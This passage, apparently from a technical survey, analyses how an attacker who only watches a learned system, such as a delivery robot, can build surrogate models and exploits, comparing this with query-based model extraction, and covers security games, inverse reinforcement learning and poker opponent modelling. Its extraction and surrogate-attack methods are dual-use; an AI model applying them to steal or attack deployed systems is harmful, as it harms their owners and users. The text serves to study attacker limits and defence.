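A passive observer learns only from situations that the system happens to encounter. Surrogates built from such records produced working attacks in the Atari and robot car experiments, but someone who could choose the inputs might have learned the same things much faster, or found weaknesses that no recording contains. The size of the observer's disadvantage depends on what the attack requires.

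### Rare situations

Suppose the delivery robot has a weakness that shows in one state in 100,000, perhaps when low sun, wet paving and a reflective jacket coincide. If each recorded state independently shows the weakness with probability $p$, the chance that a record of $n$ states misses it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If each state has a probability $p=1/100{,}000$ of showing the weakness, an observer who records $n=10{,}000$ states has a chance of about $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the observer needs about $3/p$ states, or 300,000.

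Film reveals less than the same number of independent states because successive frames resemble each other. If the dangerous combination lasts for 100 frames whenever it occurs, and still makes up one frame in 100,000, it begins only once in ten million frames. A continuous recording of 10,000 frames, about 17 minutes at ten frames a second, would then miss it 99.9% of the time. But an attacker needs only one weakness. If the robot had 1,000 weaknesses, each showing in one state in 100,000, then 10,000 independent states would reveal about 95 of them on average.

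In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) measured how hard it is to find rare errors by random sampling. They trained 150 small Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to recognise correct sums of two ten-bit numbers. Ten of these passed all the training and validation checks but still made mistakes on held-out examples, and no two made the same mistake. Ten well-chosen examples would be enough to expose all ten models, but uniform sampling needed 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the pool, for a 95% chance of exposing them all.

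But choosing those ten examples requires knowing where the errors are, which permission to ask questions does not provide. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove a limit that applies to chosen examples. A fixed set of $t$ input bits has $2^t$ possible patterns. For each pattern, one extra component is enough to build a model that differs from the original only on inputs with that pattern. Each example rules out at most one of these models, so ruling out all of them takes at least $2^t$ examples, or more than a million for 20 bits. Probing is therefore not much better than watching for finding an isolated fault when the rest of the system's behaviour gives no sign of it.

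### What a surrogate can fill in

An attacker can exploit a weakness they never observed. They can search a surrogate for failures on inputs that the target has never received, such as the altered game frames that Inkawhich and colleagues used. The coverage arithmetic limits what they can observe, but they can infer more than that.

The inference fails when the target's behaviour on the record doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the target responds to a weighted sum $w\cdot s$ of its inputs, and every recorded state lies in a subspace $V$, as might happen if all the filming took place in daylight. For any direction $u$ perpendicular to $V$,

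$$(w+u)\cdot s=w\cdot s\quad\text{for every recorded } s$$

so the record fits $w$ and $w+u$ equally well. The surrogate still has some weight in the direction $u$, but that weight comes from its starting values and its training method. An attack that depends on $u$ is a guess about the target.

A surrogate's prediction for unrecorded situations may be a good guess if the surrogate has learned features similar to the target's, but it is unreliable if the target follows a separate rule in those situations. For instance, engineers might have given the robot a special routine for ambulances. The watermarks in the extraction experiments of Chen, Guo and colleagues were such a case, and the copies did not reproduce them. An attack may also succeed at first and then fail because it drives the target into states that the record lacks. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this happened with their attack.

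### Random examples and chosen questions

Learning theory models passive learning and query learning separately. In passive learning, usually studied as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner receives examples drawn independently from some distribution, each with the target's response. It must produce a hypothesis whose error on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In query learning, the learner picks any input, including one that would never arise naturally, and receives the target's response. An observer resembles the passive learner, although the examples in real recordings are rarely independent.

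An observer needs far more examples to locate a threshold than someone who can choose the inputs. Suppose a robot rates each obstacle from 0 to 1 and stops when the rating exceeds some unknown $w$. Someone who can choose the ratings tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval that contains $w$. After ten tries it is $2^{-10}$ wide, just under 0.001. An observer has to wait for ratings close to $w$ on both sides. If the ratings are uniformly distributed and the observer guesses the midpoint between the highest rating that didn't stop the robot and the lowest that did, the guess after $n$ examples is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability of about $e^{-2\varepsilon n}$. The guess is therefore within 0.001 of $w$ about 86% of the time after 1,000 examples and 95% of the time after 1,500. To become a thousand times more accurate, the person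 choosing the ratings needs about ten more tries, while the observer needs about a thousand times as many examples.

The PAC guarantee weights each error by how often that input arises. If obstacles rated near $w$ are rare, a surrogate can predict almost every stop correctly and still put the threshold in the wrong place. That is good enough for a competitor who wants a working robot, but an attacker who wants to nudge an obstacle just past the threshold needs to know exactly where the threshold is.

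Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, applied this theory to copying commercial models. They showed that any query-learning algorithm can be used as an extraction attack with the same number of queries. Their main test case was the halfspace, a classifier that answers yes when a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs is positive. To reach error $\varepsilon$, passive learning takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, while query algorithms take roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With 64 inputs, 900 queries costing nine cents recovered the weights to within $10^{-4}$. When the server gave a false answer 40% of the time, the attack took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65.

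In one test, random inputs worked better than query algorithms against a defence that draws a slightly different model for each query. The algorithms failed because their queries cluster near the decision boundary, where the defence made the answers almost random. A much cruder method succeeded. It adds up the random inputs that receive a yes, subtracts those that receive a no, and uses the direction of the total as its estimate of the weights. This took up to 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and around ten million for 0.001. The attacker still sent those inputs, so a pure observer could use the method only if the system's ordinary inputs were spread about as evenly.

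Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for some targets active learning, which uses queries, needs about as many examples as passive learning. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) examines learners that must also check whether the data fit the assumptions behind their guarantee. It proves that queries can speed up such learning by at most a polynomial factor when the target need not fit the learner's class of models exactly.

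### Learning neural networks from examples

For neural networks, the computation needed to learn from examples is often a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. In the results below, a problem is "hard" if no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in its size, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard. The ReLU networks consist of layers of units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs to the networks follow a normal distribution.

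| Target | From random examples | From chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights | Polynomial time, since 2026 | Polynomial time |
| One hidden layer, output weights of either sign | Hard with slightly noisy outputs; open without noise or bias terms | Polynomial time |
| Two hidden layers | Hard even without noise | Open in 2022 |
| Some larger fixed number of layers | Hard | Hard |
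| One attention layer with $H$ heads | Exponential in $H$ in the worst case | $4Hd^2-2H+1$ queries |

The positive result for random examples comes from Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), whose *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* gave the first algorithm with a running time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of units and the accuracy together. It requires positive output weights, so no unit can cancel another. This is a serious restriction for a network that must weigh evidence for stopping against evidence for going. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved the hardness result for slightly noisy outputs. The results for deeper networks come from Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, who also showed that at some fixed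 depth learning remains hard even when the learner can choose any inputs it likes.

Attention, the part of a Transformer that decides how much each token contributes, shows why choice helps. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied a single attention head with a hidden matrix $W$ and a hidden vector $v$, each token being a list of $d$ numbers. A one-token input $x$ gives attention nothing to weigh, so the output is simply $x\cdot v$, and $d$ such questions reveal $v$. The questioner then sends two tokens, $u+e_j$ and $e_j$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The output is

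$$y=v_j+\sigma(u\cdot w_j)\,(u\cdot v)$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$ and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only $u\cdot w_j$ is unknown, so the questioner solves for it and obtains one linear equation in the entries of $w_j$. Repeating this $d$ times for each column recovers the whole matrix, for a total of $d^2+d$ questions, or 4,160 when $d=64$. An observer usually records much longer inputs, whose outputs mix the effects of many tokens, and can't ask for a shorter one.

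Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extended the method to several heads. It needs 131,057 queries for eight heads with $d=64$. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, gave an algorithm that learns from random examples, but the exponent of its running time grows with the cube of the number of heads. Kim and Kim caution that the two results are not directly comparable, because the learners see different outputs. Their learner also recovers exact parameters, whereas Chen and Li's only has to predict well. Both studies concern a single layer that returns numbers, which is very different from a commercial chatbot that returns text.

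Attackers who can query a network also have difficulty recovering deep ones. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), some units in networks trained on small images are active for practically every input. Finding an input that switches off one of these units can take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth, and unrecovered units cause errors when attackers try to recover later layers.

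These hardness results do not show that a real robot is safe from an observer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading such a theorem as proof that small networks are impossible to train in practice. The theorems concern the hardest networks to learn of a given size, and the surrogates in the Atari experiments learned from recordings without difficulty. The results rule out a method guaranteed to work on every network, but an attacker who can settle for a rough surrogate does not need one.

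### Several goals for the same behaviour

An observer who knew the robot's goal could predict its behaviour in situations where a copied policy can only extrapolate. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell identified its central difficulty, which they called "degeneracy", in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal.

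A constant reward is the simplest example. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and let the reward depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, sets out Ng and Russell's condition for $\pi$ to be optimal, which is that for every state $s$ and action $a$

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

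If every state gives the same reward $c$, then $V^\pi(s)=c/(1-\gamma)$ for every state and policy. Every policy is therefore optimal, and a constant reward is consistent with any record of behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the record gives no reason to think that the chosen reward is the true one.

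Potential-based shaping produces a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When the discounted rewards along a route are added up, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel and the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Suppose the robot goes from the street to a gate and then to a door, where it receives a reward of 10, and $\gamma=0.9$. Its return is $0.9\times10=9$. Now let $\Phi$ be 4 in the street, 6 at the gate and 0 at the door. The two steps give rewards of 1.4 and 4, for a return of $1.4+0.9\times4=5$. Waiting one step in the street first lowers the return by 0.9 under either reward. A robot rewarded only for deliveries therefore behaves identically to one that is also rewarded for reaching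 gates. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics and starting states.

### Which ambiguities matter to an attacker

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether an ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ what somebody wants to work out from $R$. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so the ambiguities they find would remain after any amount of observation.

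By this test, shaping does not hinder an attacker who wants to induce the worst action at the worst moment. It lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. It matters to an attacker who wants to know on which of two streets the robot would lose more by being trapped, because $\Phi$ can change the comparison between states. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant affects neither choice, although the attacker then can't convert the robot's losses into money.

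Other ambiguities matter once the attacker changes the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe a transformation that moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose pressing the button at a crossing turns the lights green half the time. The robot might earn 10 for a green light and nothing otherwise, or 5 whatever the lights do. If using a footbridge earns 4, and later rewards don't matter, the robot presses the button under both rewards. An attacker then disables the lights. A robot that adapts will switch to the footbridge under the first reward and keep pressing the button under the second, and the attacker could not have predicted which from any footage of the working crossing. But if the robot's policy is fixed, it will probably keep pressing the button under either reward, so a copy of the policy is more useful to the attacker than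 a theory of the robot's goal.

All of this assumes that the robot pursues its goal well. Without that assumption the ambiguity is much greater, since a robot that maximises $R$ behaves exactly like one that minimises $-R$. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to resolve this. Knowing that developers normally train an agent to increase its reward gives the observer of a trained system some help. But an attacker is looking for mistakes, which is where the assumption of competence is weakest. If the robot stops at dark patches on the pavement, it may be mistaking shadows for holes, or it may have learned to be cautious. An attacker can stop it by painting a dark patch in either case, but the difference matters if the trick needs to work next year, because the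 company is more likely to correct a mistake.

### Untested and outdated exploits

Unlike an attacker who can query the system, one who only observes it cannot test an exploit before the attack. Learning theorists also study equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a whole hypothesis and finds out whether it is correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial service that offered them, so even paying customers have to check their copies of a model one input at a time.

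An observer can check a surrogate against recordings that weren't used to train it. If it matches the target on 10,000 independent states, the observer can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about three ordinary states in 10,000. But the exploit is meant to create an unusual state. Zhao and colleagues' surrogates predicted ordinary play well, yet attacks crafted on them did hardly more damage than noise. Sometimes a better test occurs by chance. If the attacker plans to stop the robot with a striped board, a passer-by in a striped coat may show whether stripes have any effect. The observer can't arrange this, though, and will have to wait longer for such an event if the exploit is more unusual.

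Preparing several exploits helps if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent exploits that each have a 20% chance of success give an 89% chance that at least one works. Exploits from the same surrogate are unlikely to be independent, because one error in the surrogate may make all of them fail. Each failed attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

Observations can also go out of date if the target is still learning or its owner updates it. Suppose the company updates the robot every week and each update has a 5% chance of removing a particular weakness. After 30 weeks, the weakness survives with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. If the window provides 10,000 independent states a week, the observer needs the same 30 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing a weakness that shows in one state in 100,000. A weakness seen early in that period may therefore be gone by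 the end of it. A surrogate trained on old and new recordings together also learns a mixture of several versions of the policy rather than the current one.

Continued watching reveals some of these changes. If the robot starts taking corners more slowly, an afternoon of film may show it. But an observer cannot see a change in how the robot handles a rare situation until that situation occurs, and can infer little from a change at corners about whether the weakness is still there. Learners that ask for help may reveal more about what is changing.

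Some exploits can still work after an update. Fan and colleagues succeeded using recordings of a different controller, which suggests that an exploit based on the task itself could survive a new version of the policy. An exploit that depends on the exact position of a decision boundary would probably stop working.

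## Planning against an opponent whose habits have been watched

An opponent can also take advantage of a system that makes no mistakes. If the delivery robot takes the canal path on most evenings, a thief who can predict this can wait there to steal a parcel, without training a surrogate model or fooling any camera.

Game theorists call the resulting plan a best response. The observer counts how often the target does each thing, which gives an estimated probability $\hat p(b)$ for each behaviour $b$. The observer then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected gain:

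$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_b \hat p(b)\,u(a,b)$$

where $u(a,b)$ is the gain from doing $a$ while the target does $b$. If the robot took the canal path on 14 of 20 evenings and the high street on the other six, a thief who values all parcels equally should wait by the canal.

Forecasting common behaviour takes little data. After $n$ independent observations, the estimated frequency of a behaviour with true probability $p$ is typically wrong by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the thief, this error is ten percentage points after 20 evenings and five after 100. Finding a rare weakness, by contrast, might take hundreds of thousands of recorded states. But the target can counter forecasting simply by behaving unpredictably.

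### A guard with two targets

A Stackelberg security game models a defender who expects to be watched. The defender moves first by committing to a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker learns the probabilities by watching, then attacks the target with the highest expected gain. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two American security programs built on this model. One places police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns armed air marshals to flights.

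Suppose a single guard can cover either target A or target B each day. An attack on the uncovered target gains 3 at A or 1 at B, and an attack on the covered target gains 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. If the guard covers A with probability $p$, an attack on A gains $3(1-p)$ on average and an attack on B gains $p$. The attacker picks the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

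$$3(1-p)=p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac34$$

The attacker then gains 0.75 at either target. The defender could publish the 75% figure without losing anything, because knowing it gives the attacker no advantage over picking a target blindly. Watching helps the attacker only if the guard departs from the best proportions. For instance, if the guard splits the days equally, an attacker who has watched can gain 1.5 by attacking A.

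### Leaked habits and leaked choices

Now suppose the attacker also finds out where the guard is today, perhaps from an insider. The attacker goes to the uncovered target and gains $3(1-p)+p=3-2p$ on average.

| How often the guard covers A | Gain if the attacker knows the frequencies | Gain if the attacker also knows today's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

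Randomising helps only while the defender's choice stays hidden. A defender who expects it to leak should always guard A, which leaves B open but limits the attacker's gain to 1. If the choice leaks only on some days, with probability $q$, a defender who guards A 75% of the time loses $0.75+0.75q$ on average. This is less than the loss of 1 from always guarding A as long as $q$ is below one third.

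An observer needs a long record to learn frequencies but live access to see today's choice. The frequencies stay useful for as long as the habit lasts, while today's choice is no longer useful tomorrow. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) assumes that attackers can't use today's choice at all, because an attack takes too much planning to launch as soon as they see the day's placement. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) makes the opposite assumption for patrols, where the attacker sees the defender's current position and uses it to predict the next moves. The delivery robot could face either kind of attacker. If it draws a random route each evening, a thief who must choose a hiding place in advance won't know the route, but one who follows the robot by bicycle can learn it at the first junction.

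### When a defender need not know whether anyone is watching

A defender may do better when watched if the game is not zero-sum. The attacker may care about things the defender does not, such as publicity or the cost of the operation. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target attacked | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered |
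|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. Against an attacker who has watched, the defender covers the first pair half the time, which makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive. By assumption, the attacker settles ties in the defender's favour, so the attack falls on target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. (Without that assumption, the defender could cover the pair slightly less often to make target 1 more attractive.) Against an attacker who has not watched, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, which the attacker never wants. The defender therefore always covers the first pair, the attacker expects this and chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

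In this game, a defender who prepares for a watcher when there isn't one gets −2.5 instead of −2. The opposite mistake is much worse, since the defender gets −2 instead of 9.5. A defender who doesn't know whether somebody is watching should therefore prepare for a watcher.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if the guard may also cover any subset of the targets on a schedule. In the example, the guard could then cover target 2 every day and target 1 on two days out of three. This plan is best against a watcher, and it is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game without watching, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The Los Angeles checkpoints satisfy the condition because each covers a single target. Air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours that return to the starting point. In randomly generated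 games that did not satisfy the condition, the best plan against a watcher was still nearly always an equilibrium plan. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

Watching also reduces what the attacker needs to know. An attacker who has seen how often the defender chooses each action can plan from those frequencies and their own payoffs, without having to predict the defender's plan from the defender's goals. The difficulty of inferring a reward from behaviour is therefore no obstacle to this kind of attack.

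### A glimpse of one target

An attacker on the way to a target may see whether one other target is covered that day. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyses a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. The defender gains 1 if the attacker hits target 1 or 2 while it is covered and loses 2 if it is uncovered. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. Without a leak, the defender's best plan covers targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each, for an average result of 0. Many ways of assigning the two guards to targets achieve these frequencies, and the choice among them matters once the attacker can see whether target 1 is covered.

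| Where the two guards go | Defender's average result if target 1's status leaks |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 on two thirds of days, 3 and 4 on the rest | −4/3 |
| Any of the six pairs, with the same frequency at each target | −8/9 |
| One always at target 1, the other at 2 (5/9 of days), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 |

Under the first plan, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. The second plan mixes the pairs, so the attacker learns less from seeing that guard. The third plan, which is optimal, always covers target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there, much as always guarding A made the leak useless in the two-target game. If the leak never happens, this plan still gives −1/3 instead of 0.

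An observer who counts only how often each target is covered cannot tell the first two plans apart, although one loses 50% more than the other. An observer who wants to use a glimpse must therefore record which targets are covered together.

These combinations also make the defender's problem hard. Without leaks, one coverage probability per target is enough to describe a plan. With leaks, the defender must also decide how often to cover each pair of targets, and no real placement of guards can achieve some sets of pair probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that optimising over the achievable sets is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They show that a fast method would also find the $k$ points in a network with the most links among them, which is a known hard problem. Checking every placement is impractical, since 20 guards and 40 targets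 allow about 138 billion placements.

The optimal plan is much easier to find if only a few known targets can leak. Otherwise, the defender can keep the ordinary coverage frequencies and vary which targets are guarded together as much as possible. The standard method for turning frequencies into daily placements uses at most one more distinct placement than there are targets, so an observer could soon learn which targets are guarded together. Xu and colleagues propose shuffling the order of the targets before each draw, or drawing from the most random distribution with the right frequencies. Both methods ran within seconds on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, while the optimal method took about three minutes per game.

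### Reconnaissance inside a network

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder who is already inside a computer network and moves step by step towards a critical asset. The defender places a fixed number of sensors, each of which always catches an intruder who reaches it. An intruder with full reconnaissance knows where the sensors are. With partial reconnaissance, the intruder is unsure where they are, and the defender may influence the intruder's beliefs by planting clues. With no reconnaissance, the intruder treats every location as equally likely to have a sensor.

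In their small example, the defender has one sensor and an intruder can take three routes to the asset. Two are short and each succeeds 80% of the time if no sensor is in the way. The third is longer and succeeds 35% of the time. An intruder who can see the sensor takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time wherever the defender puts it. An intruder who picks a short route without seeing the sensor succeeds 60% of the time if the sensor is equally likely to be at any of four points.

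The 80% figure assumes that the defender cannot randomise. Kouam and Rass rule out randomising on the grounds that network administrators need clear instructions. If the defender instead put the sensor on each short route half the time, an intruder who knew these frequencies but not the current placement would succeed only 40% of the time. By "full knowledge", then, Kouam and Rass mean knowledge of the sensor's current placement, and an intruder who had learned only the defender's habits would gain much less.

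They also tested three realistic networks, assuming the intruder makes two moves on average for every check by the defender. The chance of completing at least $n$ moves before the next check is then $(2/3)^n$, or 44.4% for two moves and 13.2% for five. One network belonged to the MiR100, a mobile robot that carries goods inside buildings. Most routes through that network go through a few bottlenecks, so the same sensor placement was best against all three kinds of intruder. With five sensors, the intruder's chance of success was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded only the shortest routes.

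Reconnaissance made more difference in Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable test network with four largely separate lines of attack. The best sensor placement there depended on what the intruder knew. Five well-placed sensors reduced the intruder's chance of success to 9%, compared with 27.5% under the shortest-route rule. Likewise, a thief has little reason to study the delivery robot's habits if there is only one bridge into the neighbourhood, but good reason to if there are five.

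Kouam and Rass prove that planning for an intruder with partial knowledge does at least as well on average as planning for one with full knowledge. The result holds only if the intruder's beliefs follow the distribution that the defender assumes. A defender who plants false clues can't easily check whether the intruder believes them.

### Watching for a limited time

Real attackers don't learn exact frequencies, because watching costs money, delays the attack and risks arrest. An and colleagues suppose that an attacker starts with a belief about the defender and updates it after each observed placement. If the attacker initially considers all $N$ placements equally likely, then after $\tau$ observations the estimated probability of placement $A$ is

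$$\hat p(A)=\frac{o_A+\alpha+1}{\tau+N(\alpha+1)}$$

where $o_A$ is the number of times the attacker saw $A$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the initial belief harder to change.

In the example of the guard with two targets, with $\alpha=0$, an attacker who sees the guard at A once estimates a probability of $2/3$ that the guard covers A. An attack on A then appears to gain 1 and an attack on B only $2/3$, so the attacker chooses A. Seeing the guard at B instead would make A look even better. A defender who knows that the attacker will look only once should therefore always guard A, and the attack will gain nothing. But if the attacker has been watching for months, they will attack B and gain 1, more than the 0.75 that the ordinary plan allows.

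The defender sometimes does better when the attacker observes more. In a zero-sum example by An and colleagues, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99. After one observation, the attacker always chooses the target that was not covered, and the defender's best average result is −0.497. After two observations, the attacker may have seen each target covered once, and in that case chooses the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by covering that target about 61% of the time, which improves the average result to −0.469.

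The researchers also measured how much a defender loses by misjudging how many observations the attacker has made. They used random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. Against an attacker who had made ten observations, a defender who prepared for a perfectly informed attacker lost 26.2 points compared with the best plan, and one who prepared for a single observation lost 41.0. Overestimating the number of observations generally led to a smaller loss than underestimating it by the same amount. However, the attacker's initial belief in these games had as much weight as 55 observations, so ten real ones barely changed it, and the defender knew that belief exactly. Much of the best plan's advantage may therefore come from facing an attacker whose beliefs were unusually predictable and slow to change.

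Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that the defender often need not estimate the length of surveillance at all. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, let $m$ be the number of guards, $d$ the most targets that one guard can cover at once and $k$ the number of observations. Their proof shows that preparing for a perfectly informed attacker costs the defender at most

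$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}}+\frac{2}{mdk+1}$$

For one guard who covers one target, the limit is about 0.17 after 1,000 observations. After 20, it is about 0.88, nearly half the range of possible payoffs, so the guarantee is reassuring only against attackers who watch for a long time. The guarantee also fails outside zero-sum games, where Blum and colleagues construct a case in which the loss stays near 0.5 even with many observations. An and colleagues used random games that were not zero-sum, so their results are compatible with those of Blum and colleagues.

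### Opponent models from poker hands

An agent that plays a complex game has habits in billions of situations, while a guard has only a few possible placements. Poker researchers have studied how to exploit such an agent from a record of its play. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) used between 100 and one million observed hands of two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their target was a computer player similar to one called Orange, which was close to optimal but too aggressive. In the simplified version of the game they used for their calculations, even a perfect counter-strategy could win only 0.028 bets per hand from this target.

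The model of the target is a table of frequencies. If the target raised in 7 of 10 recorded visits to a situation, the model gives a raise there a probability of 0.7. For situations with no recorded visits, the default prediction is that the target calls, meaning that it matches the other player's bet.

A best response to this model assumes that the model is entirely accurate. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson and colleagues, 2007) had proposed a more cautious method, the restricted Nash response. It computes the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible. With $p=0$ the result is an equilibrium strategy, which does not depend on the record, and with $p=1$ it is a full best response.

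Johanson and Bowling found that this method could still rely too much on the model. As $p$ rose, the counter-strategies won more from the model, but beyond some point they won less from the target. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, counter-strategies with a higher $p$ won less from the target and would have lost more to a strong opponent.

The source of the hands also mattered. There were two records of a million hands each, one of the target playing against a program called Probe and one of the target playing against itself. Only the Probe record was useful for computing restricted Nash responses. Probe never folds and chooses at random between calling and raising, which keeps the hand going and forces the target into situations it would rarely reach in ordinary play. Using Probe is therefore an active way of collecting data, while a passive observer's record is closer to the self-play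 record.

The remedy was to trust the model separately in each situation. In one version of this method, the data biased response, the probability that the opponent follows the model in situation $I$ is

$$P_{\text{conf}}(I)=P_{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{n_I}{10},\,1\right)$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the record shows the target acting in that situation and $P_{\max}$ is a limit chosen in advance. In situations that the record lacks, the counter-strategy prepares for the strongest possible opponent instead of guessing. With this change, the self-play record also produced useful counter-strategies, though Probe's record remained better. Small records did little harm, but 100 or 1,000 hands gave only a very small gain. A passive record can therefore support exploitation of a complex agent, provided it is long and the observer does not fill its gaps with assumptions.

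These records also showed both players' cards in every hand, whereas a spectator at a real table doesn't see the cards of a player who folds. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) doesn't assume that all cards are revealed, and it limits the opponent to strategies consistent with the observed play. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game, its counter-strategies beat the equilibrium result after fewer than 100 observed games on average. The data again came from a player who probed the opponent by never folding.

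### How an exploiter becomes exploitable

A best response is usually a fixed choice, which makes the exploiter predictable too. Suppose an attacker has seen the guard at A on 90% of days and decides to attack B. The expected gain is 0.9 if the guard keeps this habit, but zero if the guard has since moved to B. The attacker could instead attack A with probability $1/4$ and B with probability $3/4$, which gains 0.75 on average wherever the guard is. If the guard has either kept the old habit or moved to B for good, always attacking B has a higher expected gain than randomizing only when the attacker is more than $0.75/0.9$, or about 83%, sure that the habit continues.

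The exploiter may also be slow to discover the mistake. According to Johanson and Bowling, luck affects each hand of poker so much that detecting a difference of 0.01 bets per hand can take more than a million hands, as many as their largest record contained.

A model of an opponent can be wrong because the record is short, because the opponent has changed, or because the opponent has set a trap. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who first plays one way and then takes advantage of anyone who adapts to it. In poker, setting the trap costs money because the opponent has to play badly for a while. Against a purely passive observer, the opponent may lose nothing. For example, a guard can stand at A every day while the attacker is only watching, since nobody attacks B in the meantime.

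The trap works, however, only if the defender knows when the watching will end. An and colleagues assume that defenders usually don't know this and so can't change their strategy in time. The observer has a similar difficulty with a target that keeps adapting. *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), which builds probabilistic models of poker players, assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic but notes that modelling opponents who learn is difficult even in very small games.

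## What a system reveals while it is still learning

Someone who can choose which obstacles the delivery robot meets needs far fewer examples to find its stopping threshold than an observer who waits for ordinary events. A system that is still learning often chooses its own examples, and an observer who sees those choices also needs fewer examples.

Suppose a robot rates each obstacle from 0 to 1 but does not yet know the rating at which it should stop. It asks a human operator aloud about an obstacle rated 0.5, and the operator answers over an encrypted link, so an eavesdropper hears only the question. If the robot next asks about an obstacle rated 0.75, the operator must have told it to keep going at 0.5, and if it asks about 0.25 instead, the operator must have told it to stop. An efficient learner bases each question on the answers so far, so an eavesdropper can infer those answers from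 the questions.

The subject of a learning system's questions can reveal its weaknesses too. A robot that keeps asking about wet leaves probably handles them badly, and an attacker can try wet leaves against it without hearing the answers. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, because the robot is asking so that it can correct the weakness.

### Searching for a number while somebody listens

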